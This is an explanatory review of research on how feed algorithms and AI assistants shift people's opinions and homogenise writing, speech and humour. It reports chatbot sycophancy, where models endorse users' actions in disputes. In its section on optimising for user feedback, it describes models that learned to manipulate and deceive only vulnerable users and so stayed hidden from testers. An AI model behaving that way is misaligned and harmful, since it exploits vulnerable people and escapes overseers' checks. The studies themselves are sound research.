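A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows why the narrower reading is safer. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on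 as well as off.

| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, while switching it off changed hardly anything. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, people who switched it on ended up 0.12 standard deviations further to the right than those who stayed on the chronological feed. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. After seven weeks, the people who switched it on had the same views of Volodymyr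 Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, as long-standing users of the algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues think the lasting effect comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and it favoured conservative content and political activists. Some users followed the activists they found there, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of using it still follows the accounts they found through it.

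If Facebook's algorithm had influenced people in a similar way, switching it off in 2020 would have come too late to detect the influence. The X experiment supports this explanation, because switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect there either. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less polarised. Unlike switching off the algorithm, leaving the platform also removes the posts from accounts people follow.

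There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed tended to be older and better educated. The result remained after adjusting for such differences, but these people may have had personalities that made them react more strongly. Only 1,206 of the participants started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. The effect on the question about Trump could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percentage points. The platforms also differ, and nobody in the Facebook and Instagram experiment switched an algorithm on.

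The results also depend on what researchers measure. On X, neither switch affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much warmer they feel towards their own party than towards the other. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary by the University of St.Gallen, one of the researchers' institutions, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

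Feelings towards the other party can shift quickly, though, when people's exposure to hostile political posts changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe a 10-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then changed where those posts appeared in people's feeds. *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, a press release from AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, reports that even small changes in exposure to hostile posts measurably influenced feelings towards the opposing party within days.

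Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to stir up such feelings. Replacing a whole algorithm changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, users saw less incivility but more untrustworthy content. That could partly explain the null result, but the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two changes.

It is less clear why X's algorithm moved people to the right. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so the shift may be a by-product of promoting whatever gets a reaction. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his political preferences may not be the reason. To establish an influence incentive, researchers would have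 to show that people whose views had changed then engaged more *because* of the change. Engagement rose when people switched the algorithm on, but more entertaining posts alone could explain that.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Chatbots can also change people without being instructed to, by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Suppose the daughter argues with her father, describes the argument to a chatbot and asks whether she was wrong. The chatbot has only her side of the story, and her approval is the easiest thing for its developer to measure.

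In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

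Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants read an invented dispute along with either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 participants talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up one version of the AI to flatter about as often as commercial models do and another not to flatter.

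After talking to the flattering AI about their own conflict, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the invented disputes, at about 2 and 1.5 points, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things, which may explain part of the effect.

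These experiments compared two AIs, so some of the gap could come from the less flattering AI making people doubt themselves, which might be good or bad depending on the quarrel. Participants answered the questions straight after the conversation and reported what they intended to do. Someone who felt vindicated then may still have apologised later. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and reaches the same overall conclusion.

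In both 2025 experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more flattering. This isn't enough to show an influence incentive. People would probably still enjoy flattery if it left their judgement unchanged, so the overconfidence looks mostly like a by-product. But if people who have become surer of themselves come back for flattery more often, their overconfidence also raises the model's score.

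### What turns up in real conversations

A laboratory conversation about one quarrel may not resemble ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a method meant to protect users' privacy, and looked for signs that a conversation could *disempower* someone. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them or that they had a grand destiny. In others, it judged the morality of people who weren't there, or wrote a personal message that the user then appeared to send word for word.

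Of these, moral verdicts come closest to changing someone's values. If the daughter asks whether her father is selfish and gets a firm yes, she may adopt a judgement she would not have reached by her own standards. A single verdict needn't change those standards, but someone who asks for verdicts every week gets less practice at applying their own standards, as the wearers of the earring got less practice at deciding.

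Severe potential for disempowerment occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the share of people who have at least one such conversation in a year is probably higher. Someone who has ten conversations a week has about 520 a year. If one in a thousand were severe and these were spread at random, about 40% of such users would have at least one in a year. But they aren't spread at random. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so a small number of people may have many severe conversations while most have none.

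The analysis concerns the potential for disempowerment, so it doesn't establish that anyone's values or beliefs changed. A person who tells Claude about a conspiracy against them may have believed in it for years, and one who sends a message Claude wrote word for word may have agreed with all of it. To find out, researchers would need to interview users before and after their conversations. Still, users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more of this potential, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found in the laboratory. Such conversations also became more common over time, although that could be due to changes in who uses the system as well as changes in the system.

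### Writing with an assistant that has an opinion

Experiments on writing assistants are less direct evidence, because the researchers gave the assistant its opinion, but the people using it hadn't asked to be persuaded. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

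People who wrote with an AI assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone. An assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains some of this, but participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant still affected those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

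In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Both shifts are somewhat larger than the effect of seven weeks of X's algorithm on political views, though the results aren't really comparable. The writing experiment measured opinions within minutes, on a topic about which few people have fixed views, whereas X's users answered questions about Trump and the war in Ukraine.

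Few people noticed the slant. 10% found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had thought before they started writing, and the assistant had affected these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking people whether an AI has changed their minds will therefore miss some of the change, because they may misremember what they thought before.

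A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, avoids this problem. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people and covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers recorded the opinions of the second experiment's 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. Those who then wrote with the slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it didn't.

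Scientific American reports that biased AI autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes even among people who didn't use them, so reading them seems to be enough. Warning people about the bias made little difference. The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a second-hand summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

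An AI's suggestion may affect what people write even when they reject it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) finds that people who write with AI shift from searching their own memory for ideas to evaluating and elaborating the ideas on the screen. For example, a father starting a letter to his son's school about homework might have remembered an argument of his own if the suggestion had appeared ten seconds later, and rejecting the suggestion doesn't bring that argument to mind.

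AI can influence perceptual judgements as well as opinions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw the answer of a biased AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Interacting with the AI also made participants' own judgements more biased.

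A language model may pick up a slant from its training text, so a developer could produce a slanted assistant without meaning to. The experiments show how such a slant could affect users, but they can't show how often commercial assistants have one, or whether many assistants with different slants would push people in one direction.

### A model that learns whom to manipulate

In all the experiments with chatbots and writing assistants so far, the researchers chose how the AI would behave. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate users on its own. They trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviours and training strengthens those that earn reward. The reward was approval from simulated users, much like a thumbs-up.

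The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. In one set of tests, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everybody else.

A simple example shows why training can produce such a split. Suppose vulnerable users give a manipulative reply a thumbs-up, all other users give it a thumbs-down, and nobody rates an ordinary reply. If 2 of 100 users are vulnerable, a model that manipulates everyone gets 2 thumbs up and 98 thumbs down, so training discourages this. A model that manipulates only the vulnerable users gets 2 thumbs up and no thumbs down, which is a better score than it would get by never manipulating anyone. To do this, the model only has to recognize what vulnerable users tend to write.

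Such behaviour is hard to catch. A tester who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable ones. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the vulnerable users are satisfied. Reports from a thousand happy households would therefore be little evidence of how the assistant in the family's kitchen behaves with a lonely child.

In the terms Krueger and colleagues use, the incentive in this study was present, revealed and pursued, and in a language model instead of a toy learner. That partly answers the sceptic's doubt about whether a real learning method would find such behaviour. But we can't estimate from the simulation how many real people are vulnerable to such manipulation, because Williams and Carroll set the number of vulnerable users themselves. The simulation also can't show whether manipulation would leave a real person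 with different preferences a month later, since a model could learn to get a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation without changing the user lastingly.

In real training, developers also use feedback from paid raters, who may penalise manipulation that users reward. How much this helps probably depends on whether raters see the conversations in which manipulation occurs.

### What AI can do when someone asks it to persuade

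The strongest effects on opinion come from experiments in which the AI was told to persuade people. They are evidence of what AI systems can do, not of what they do unasked. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare.

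Human debaters moved people's agreement on a British policy question by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something neutral, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of this advantage seems to come from writing more, since the AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

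When 2,782 of the participants rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate.

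The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, even when a very capable system is trying to persuade, so one flattering chat or slanted suggestion is less likely to change someone permanently. But people who use an assistant every day would hear its views again long before the effect of the last conversation had faded. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and their experiments didn't test years of daily use.

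### Opinions, behaviour and values

People may change what they say they think without changing what they do, and may change either without changing their values. The table therefore lists separately each thing researchers measured in people. It leaves out Sharma and colleagues, who didn't measure change, and Williams and Carroll, whose users were simulated.

| Study | What changed | Kind of change | Latest measurement |
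|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Time on the platforms fell; no detectable change in attitudes | Behaviour | About 3 months |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Views on current issues; accounts followed | Stated opinion and behaviour | About 7 weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings towards the other party | Stated attitude | Within 10 days |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sense of being right; willingness to make amends | Stated opinion and intention | Same session |
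| Jakesch and colleagues | View of social media; what people wrote | Stated opinion and behaviour | Same session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy attitudes; donations | Stated opinion and behaviour | 5 to 10 months for attitudes, 4.5 for donations |

None of these results shows a change in lasting values. The closest is the shift in policy priorities on X, where people who switched the algorithm on gave more weight to issues such as crime, immigration and inflation. A person can rank crime higher because they have come to care more about order, which would be a change in values. But they can also do so because they have read many posts about burglaries and now think burglary is common. In that case their values haven't changed, and accurate crime figures might restore the old ranking.

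Party identification didn't change during the seven-week experiment, but this is weak evidence that the algorithm doesn't affect values. If identity changes over years, the experiment was too short to detect an effect. Opinions and habits might also change before identity does, as Franklin and colleagues argue that behaviour often changes first. Someone who follows a dozen activists for five years gets far more exposure than the experiment provided, partly through choices that feel like their own.

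To measure values directly, researchers could give people a yearly questionnaire about general standards, such as how much honesty or loyalty matters to them. They would also need a comparison group that doesn't use the system. Nonusers become harder to find as more people adopt it, and asking long-standing users to stop may not restore their earlier values. The X experiment could measure the effect of introducing people to an algorithm only because about a quarter of its participants were still using the older kind of feed.

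## Do today's AI systems change how people write, speak and joke?

A person's writing style is easier to study than their values because people leave so many samples of it, including millions from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If writing assistants make those samples more alike, this may be the clearest present case of a change that nobody requested. Developers want the assistant to write well and each user wants a good letter, but giving all users the same help could cause *homogenisation*, a fall in the variety of what different people write, say or think.

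People's writing can become more alike without the people themselves changing. If a class of students uses the same AI assistant to polish their application letters, the letters may all sound alike even though the students talk just as they did before. Their traits have changed only if they still sound more alike when they write or speak without the assistant.

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some people ideas from a language model for short stories that they then wrote themselves. The ideas improved the stories but made them more similar to one another. Liu and Shu (2026) reanalysed the 293 stories in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. They report that the published increase in similarity was 0.56 standard deviations for writers who saw one AI idea.

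### An essay on money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a language model to use however they liked. In the second group, 28 people had the model generate less than 40% of their text or none of it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

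The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users of AI than among people who wrote without it. If 30 of every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, for example, about 51 of every 100 by heavy users would be. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without AI were with theirs. Light users' essays varied about as much as those written without AI.

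Participants chose how heavily to use the model, which weakens the comparison between heavy users and people without AI. Someone with no strong view about money may be more likely to let the model write the essay, and also more likely to write a neutral essay without it. Random assignment made the 45 people without AI comparable with the 55 who had access, but not with the heavy users among them. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as people without AI, the increase in neutral essays across everyone with access would be only about 34%.

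The result also covers only the opinions expressed in the essays. A heavy user who produced a neutral essay may still firmly believe that money brings happiness, and Abdulhai and colleagues interpret such essays as failing to convey what the writers thought. In the experiments with slanted assistants, people were also asked for their own opinions afterwards.

### Asking only for corrections

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether it is safer to write a draft first and ask AI only to edit it. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

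The researchers compared the essays' meanings using *embeddings*. A program learns to turn each text into a long list of numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, in much the same direction as one another, to a part of the map where there were no student essays. The shift was largest when the researchers asked a model to complete or expand an essay, but some remained when they asked it only to correct the grammar.

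The table compares the changes that students and models made to the first drafts in a general revision.

| Kind of word | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Usually changed by less than 5% | Up 57–90% |
| Pronouns | Usually changed by less than 5% | Down 40–60% |
| Positive words | Usually changed by less than 5% | Up 37–54% |
| Negative words | Usually changed by less than 5% | Up 24–38% |

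Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. Another student wrote that the technology might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Google's model replaced the film with "futuristic fiction".

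The students had an advantage over the models because they knew what they had meant. They may also have wanted to do as little work as possible. A human editor who had never met them might also have cut the film, so comparing the models with outside editors would help show how much of the shift is specific to AI.

People might take more care when their reputation is at stake, so Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that bans AI-generated reviews. A detection program nevertheless classified 21% of the 2026 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, although the gap is given as a full point in the study's abstract. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's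 clarity, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention whether other researchers could reproduce the work.

Each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results. But reviewers who delegate a review to AI against the rules may already have been more lenient or less attentive, which might explain them.

### How widely writing styles vary

Abdulhai and colleagues compared versions of the same essay, but to find out whether a whole community writes more alike, researchers need a measure of spread. One such measure is *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three essays score 2, 5 and 8 for complexity, and three others all score 5. Both sets average 5, but the first has a variance of 6 and the second a variance of 0.

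In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. They calculated the monthly variance in writing complexity for Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. A higher share of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

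If AI writes a tenth of the stories on a forum and its stories resemble one another, the stories there may vary less overall even if every human author writes as before.

Sourati and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which three language models polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance fell in most cases, and it fell by half when Meta's Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. But it rose when the same model corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

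Polishing also made authors' traits harder for programs to detect. The researchers trained programs to guess people's age, gender, politics and personality from their writing, then tested them on polished versions. For age group, the programs' score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from random guessing. They also guessed more often that the author was older, male or a Democrat. However, the programs were trained on unpolished writing, so they may have missed clues that polishing had changed but not removed.

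The two studies seem to disagree about whether AI changes the meaning of what people write. Sourati and colleagues report that polishing preserved meaning, because 87% of the polished texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals, where 1 is the maximum. Abdulhai and colleagues found large changes in meaning. Both could be right, because a similarity score may miss such changes. Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a student's sentence about self-driving cars would reverse its point but keep the subject and almost all the words, so the new sentence would probably score as very similar to the original.

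### A measure that depends on length

A high similarity score also means little unless unrelated texts score much lower. Many studies of homogenisation use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two texts' embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers average it over many pairs of texts and take a higher average to mean that the texts are more alike.

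Liu and Shu used DeBERTa, a popular language model, to measure how similar comments from two political forums on Reddit were, and found an average similarity of 0.92 between two randomly chosen comments. They then cut 20,000 long comments to different lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept only the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. The writers and subjects were the same at both lengths, so the increase came from length.

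It was eight times the size of a change Liu had reported in an earlier study, which seemed to show conservatives' comments becoming more alike after late 2022. Those comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. As the comments got shorter, their variety appeared to rise on the measure, so when the shrinking stopped, something seemed to have begun making them more alike.

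To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Once they accounted for length, the difference disappeared. They found that length had produced a similarly misleading result on two technical question-and-answer sites, where answers had grown longer after ChatGPT's release.

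Liu and Shu rated 10 of the 31 studies they reviewed as having at least a medium risk of such errors, though those studies' findings may still be correct. The result on short stories held up with three different embedding models but reversed when they applied a common correction. This correction subtracts the average of all the embeddings from each one, then rescales the remainders to the same length. AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so their remainders were small, and rescaling magnified accidental differences. A poor measure can therefore hide homogenisation as well as falsely indicate it.

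The criticism doesn't apply directly to Sourati and colleagues' measure of variance, because it doesn't use cosines, though length could distort a complexity score in other ways. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings, and their largest shifts came from instructions that would tend to lengthen an essay. But they repeated the analysis with different embedding models and also found large changes in word counts, so length seems unlikely to explain all their results.

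### Similar words and different ideas

A study that counts shared words could report homogenisation among people who disagree. For example, "Money buys happiness up to a point" shares three words with "Money buys no happiness at all", which contradicts it, and none with "Wealth brings joy, within limits", which makes the same claim.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) measures similarity in wording separately from similarity in ideas, using 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where contestants compete to solve the same data problem. One measure compares the words in the code, giving more weight to rare ones. On test programs, it grouped code with the same variable names. The other uses embeddings from a model trained to find code that does similar things, and it grouped test programs that used the same method.

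After ChatGPT's release, the wording became more alike, but Burtch found no significant change in the approach. The wording also converged among people who were already competing before the release, so newcomers who rely on AI don't account for all of it. The most striking example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Of the programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026.

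Burtch suggests that people become more alike in the choices they leave to the AI. For example, a contestant may ask for a particular method but not specify the seed or the variable names, leaving those to the AI. The essays on money would fit this explanation if heavy users didn't tell the AI which side to take.

His evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than his evidence that wording converged. The distance between programs in wording shrank by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. The estimated fall for approach was 0.0007, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006. Contests with more signs of AI use also had slightly more similar approaches. This distance measure uses the correction that reversed the result on short stories. A second measure, which counts how many independent ways the programs differ, avoids the final step of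 that correction and showed no narrowing in approach either. Contestants also have a reason to differ, because they are competing with one another.

Scientific papers also provide counter-evidence. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The papers had become harder to read, but that began before their authors could have used ChatGPT. The papers' vocabulary had become more varied.

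More varied vocabulary doesn't rule out homogenisation. If every author adopted the same 500 extra words, each paper would have a richer vocabulary, but the papers would also be more alike. Measuring how many phrases different papers share is a more direct test. Shared phrases became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and had returned to their historical level by 2026, so they are not evidence of lasting homogenisation by AI at this conference.

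### "Delve", "mug" and "cup"

Speech can provide better evidence than writing of a change in people, because nobody can paste an assistant's words into an unrehearsed conversation. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted talk for words that ChatGPT favours. To identify those words, they had OpenAI's models edit human writing and checked which words became more common. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

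The researchers then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They combined other words, which ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, into a mixture whose use had matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release, and used the mixture's later use as their estimate. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the estimate. In sports podcasts, it was slightly below the estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

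Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, as the public began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and newer models used it less. In science and technology podcasts it then fell to 15% below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. If people now avoid "delve" because it sounds like a chatbot, AI is still affecting how they speak.

This is evidence of influence, but not yet of homogenisation. Someone who starts saying "delve" as well as "explore" and "examine" has a larger vocabulary. Speech would become more uniform if people also dropped their own alternatives, but Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids.

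They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

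People pick up words from the chatbot about as much as they do from each other, but it is unusual for millions of people to talk to the same partner. The change also looks like a by-product, since there is no obvious way for ChatGPT to score better when its users say "delve" in conversation with other people. The experiment shows that people keep using the new words for a few minutes after they stop talking to the chatbot, but the habit would have to last much longer to count as a trait.

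### Three questions about humour

AI could affect humour in the same way, but three questions are easy to confuse: whether AI is funny, whether people's jokes become less varied when AI helps, and whether anyone's own sense of humour has changed.

To test whether AI is funny, researchers can ask strangers to rate jokes without telling them who wrote them. The result depends on whose jokes they compare with the AI's. Yampolskiy remarked that AI had not matched the best comedians by 2025, but it may still have been funnier than most fathers giving wedding speeches. A high rating also wouldn't show whether the AI had given the same joke to a hundred fathers.

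Metaphors give some idea of how varied AI's jokes might be, because metaphors and many jokes depend on an unexpected comparison. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a small version of Llama 3.1 to follow instructions, and included one odd example that compared time to a sandwich. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors about time. It had not learned the sandwich comparison, and it called time a river in 48% of its answers. They had to include five to seven copies of an odd example before the model learned it. They conclude that the tendency to call time a river comes mainly from the text used in a model's initial training, and that later training reveals and strengthens it.

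If an assistant favoured one wedding joke as strongly, two fathers who each asked it for a joke would both get that one 23% of the time. The guests at each wedding might laugh more than they would have at the father's own joke, and only people who went to many weddings would notice the repetition. But if a father tells the assistant about the day his daughter drove into the garage door and asks it to tighten the wording, his joke will probably still be unlike anyone else's. Whether AI-assisted jokes become less varied therefore depends partly on how much of the joke people leave to the AI.

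A mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) suggests why people might leave too much of their writing to AI. Each writer gains from clear, standard wording but doesn't consider how much others valued their distinctive style. The problem may be worse for jokes than for letters, because a joke is less funny once everyone has heard it. Many programmers who use the number 42, for example, may not know that it began as a joke.

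None of these studies measured whether anyone's sense of humour had changed. They examined essays, stories, code and vocabulary, so they are at most indirect evidence. A sense of humour has several parts, including what people laugh at, what jokes they make, how often they make them and how well they can tell whether a joke will hurt. The father could lose the habit of making jokes and still laugh at the same jokes as before.

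### How to test for a change in humour

A suitable experiment could use memes, familiar pictures to which people add their own captions. Researchers could recruit 1,200 adults who rarely use AI and randomly divide them into three groups. Every day for two months, everyone would write a joke caption for the same picture and send it to a friend. One group would work alone, another with a chatbot, and the third with a human partner. The third group is included because people also pick up habits from each other.

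Before the two months, just afterwards and again six months later, everyone would caption new pictures alone and rate a set of other people's jokes. Strangers who don't know which group wrote each caption would rate how funny it is and sort the captions by comic idea, so that the same joke in different words counts once. The researchers could then calculate how often two people in the same group had the same idea. A word limit would keep differences in length from distorting the ratings.

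With 400 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average funniness between two groups. That is roughly how far the slanted writing assistants shifted opinions in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The researchers would have to include everyone assigned to the chatbot in the analysis, even people who ignored it, or the study would have the same problem as the essay experiment.

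If the chatbot group's captions were more alike only during the two months, AI would have changed the captions but not the people who wrote them. If the captions were still more alike six months later, and more so than in the group with human partners, how those people make jokes would have changed. A lasting change in how they rated other people's jokes would point to a change in taste. Some participants might avoid jokes that sound like AI, as speakers did with "delve". An average might not show this, so the researchers should also check whether the group had split in two.

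Researchers would learn little about teasing from captions, because teasing depends on knowing the other person. Someone might write excellent captions with the chatbot and still joke less at dinner. Each participant could ask someone they live with to note every evening whether anybody had joked, starting a few weeks before the experiment. Adults may also be less likely to change than children, whose sense of humour is still developing. But a study of six-year-olds would have to last for years, and it would be hard to justify assigning some of them to use a chatbot to test whether it weakens their sense of humour.

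## How does this relate to value drift that happens anyway?

A six-year-old's sense of humour will change as he grows up, whether or not he talks to a chatbot. The values of the people around him will probably change too, as values did long before AI existed. So AI didn't necessarily cause the changes that come after it.

The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that most fear of AI is fear of the future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that culture can make people very different from one another, that cultures have long changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will probably have values very unlike ours even without AI. At fifty times the present rate, a thousand years of cultural change would take twenty years, so parents would live to see it.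 In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson had similarly written that faster changes in values create more scope for conflict between generations whose lives overlap, and that the younger generation has more power.

He also thinks that if people had understood past changes in advance, they would have voted against most of them. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that we must let our artificial descendants adapt to their new worlds and choose what they become.

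His first assumption is open to doubt. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange in which someone called Katja suggested that core values, such as happiness, have stayed much the same while more practical ones have changed. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

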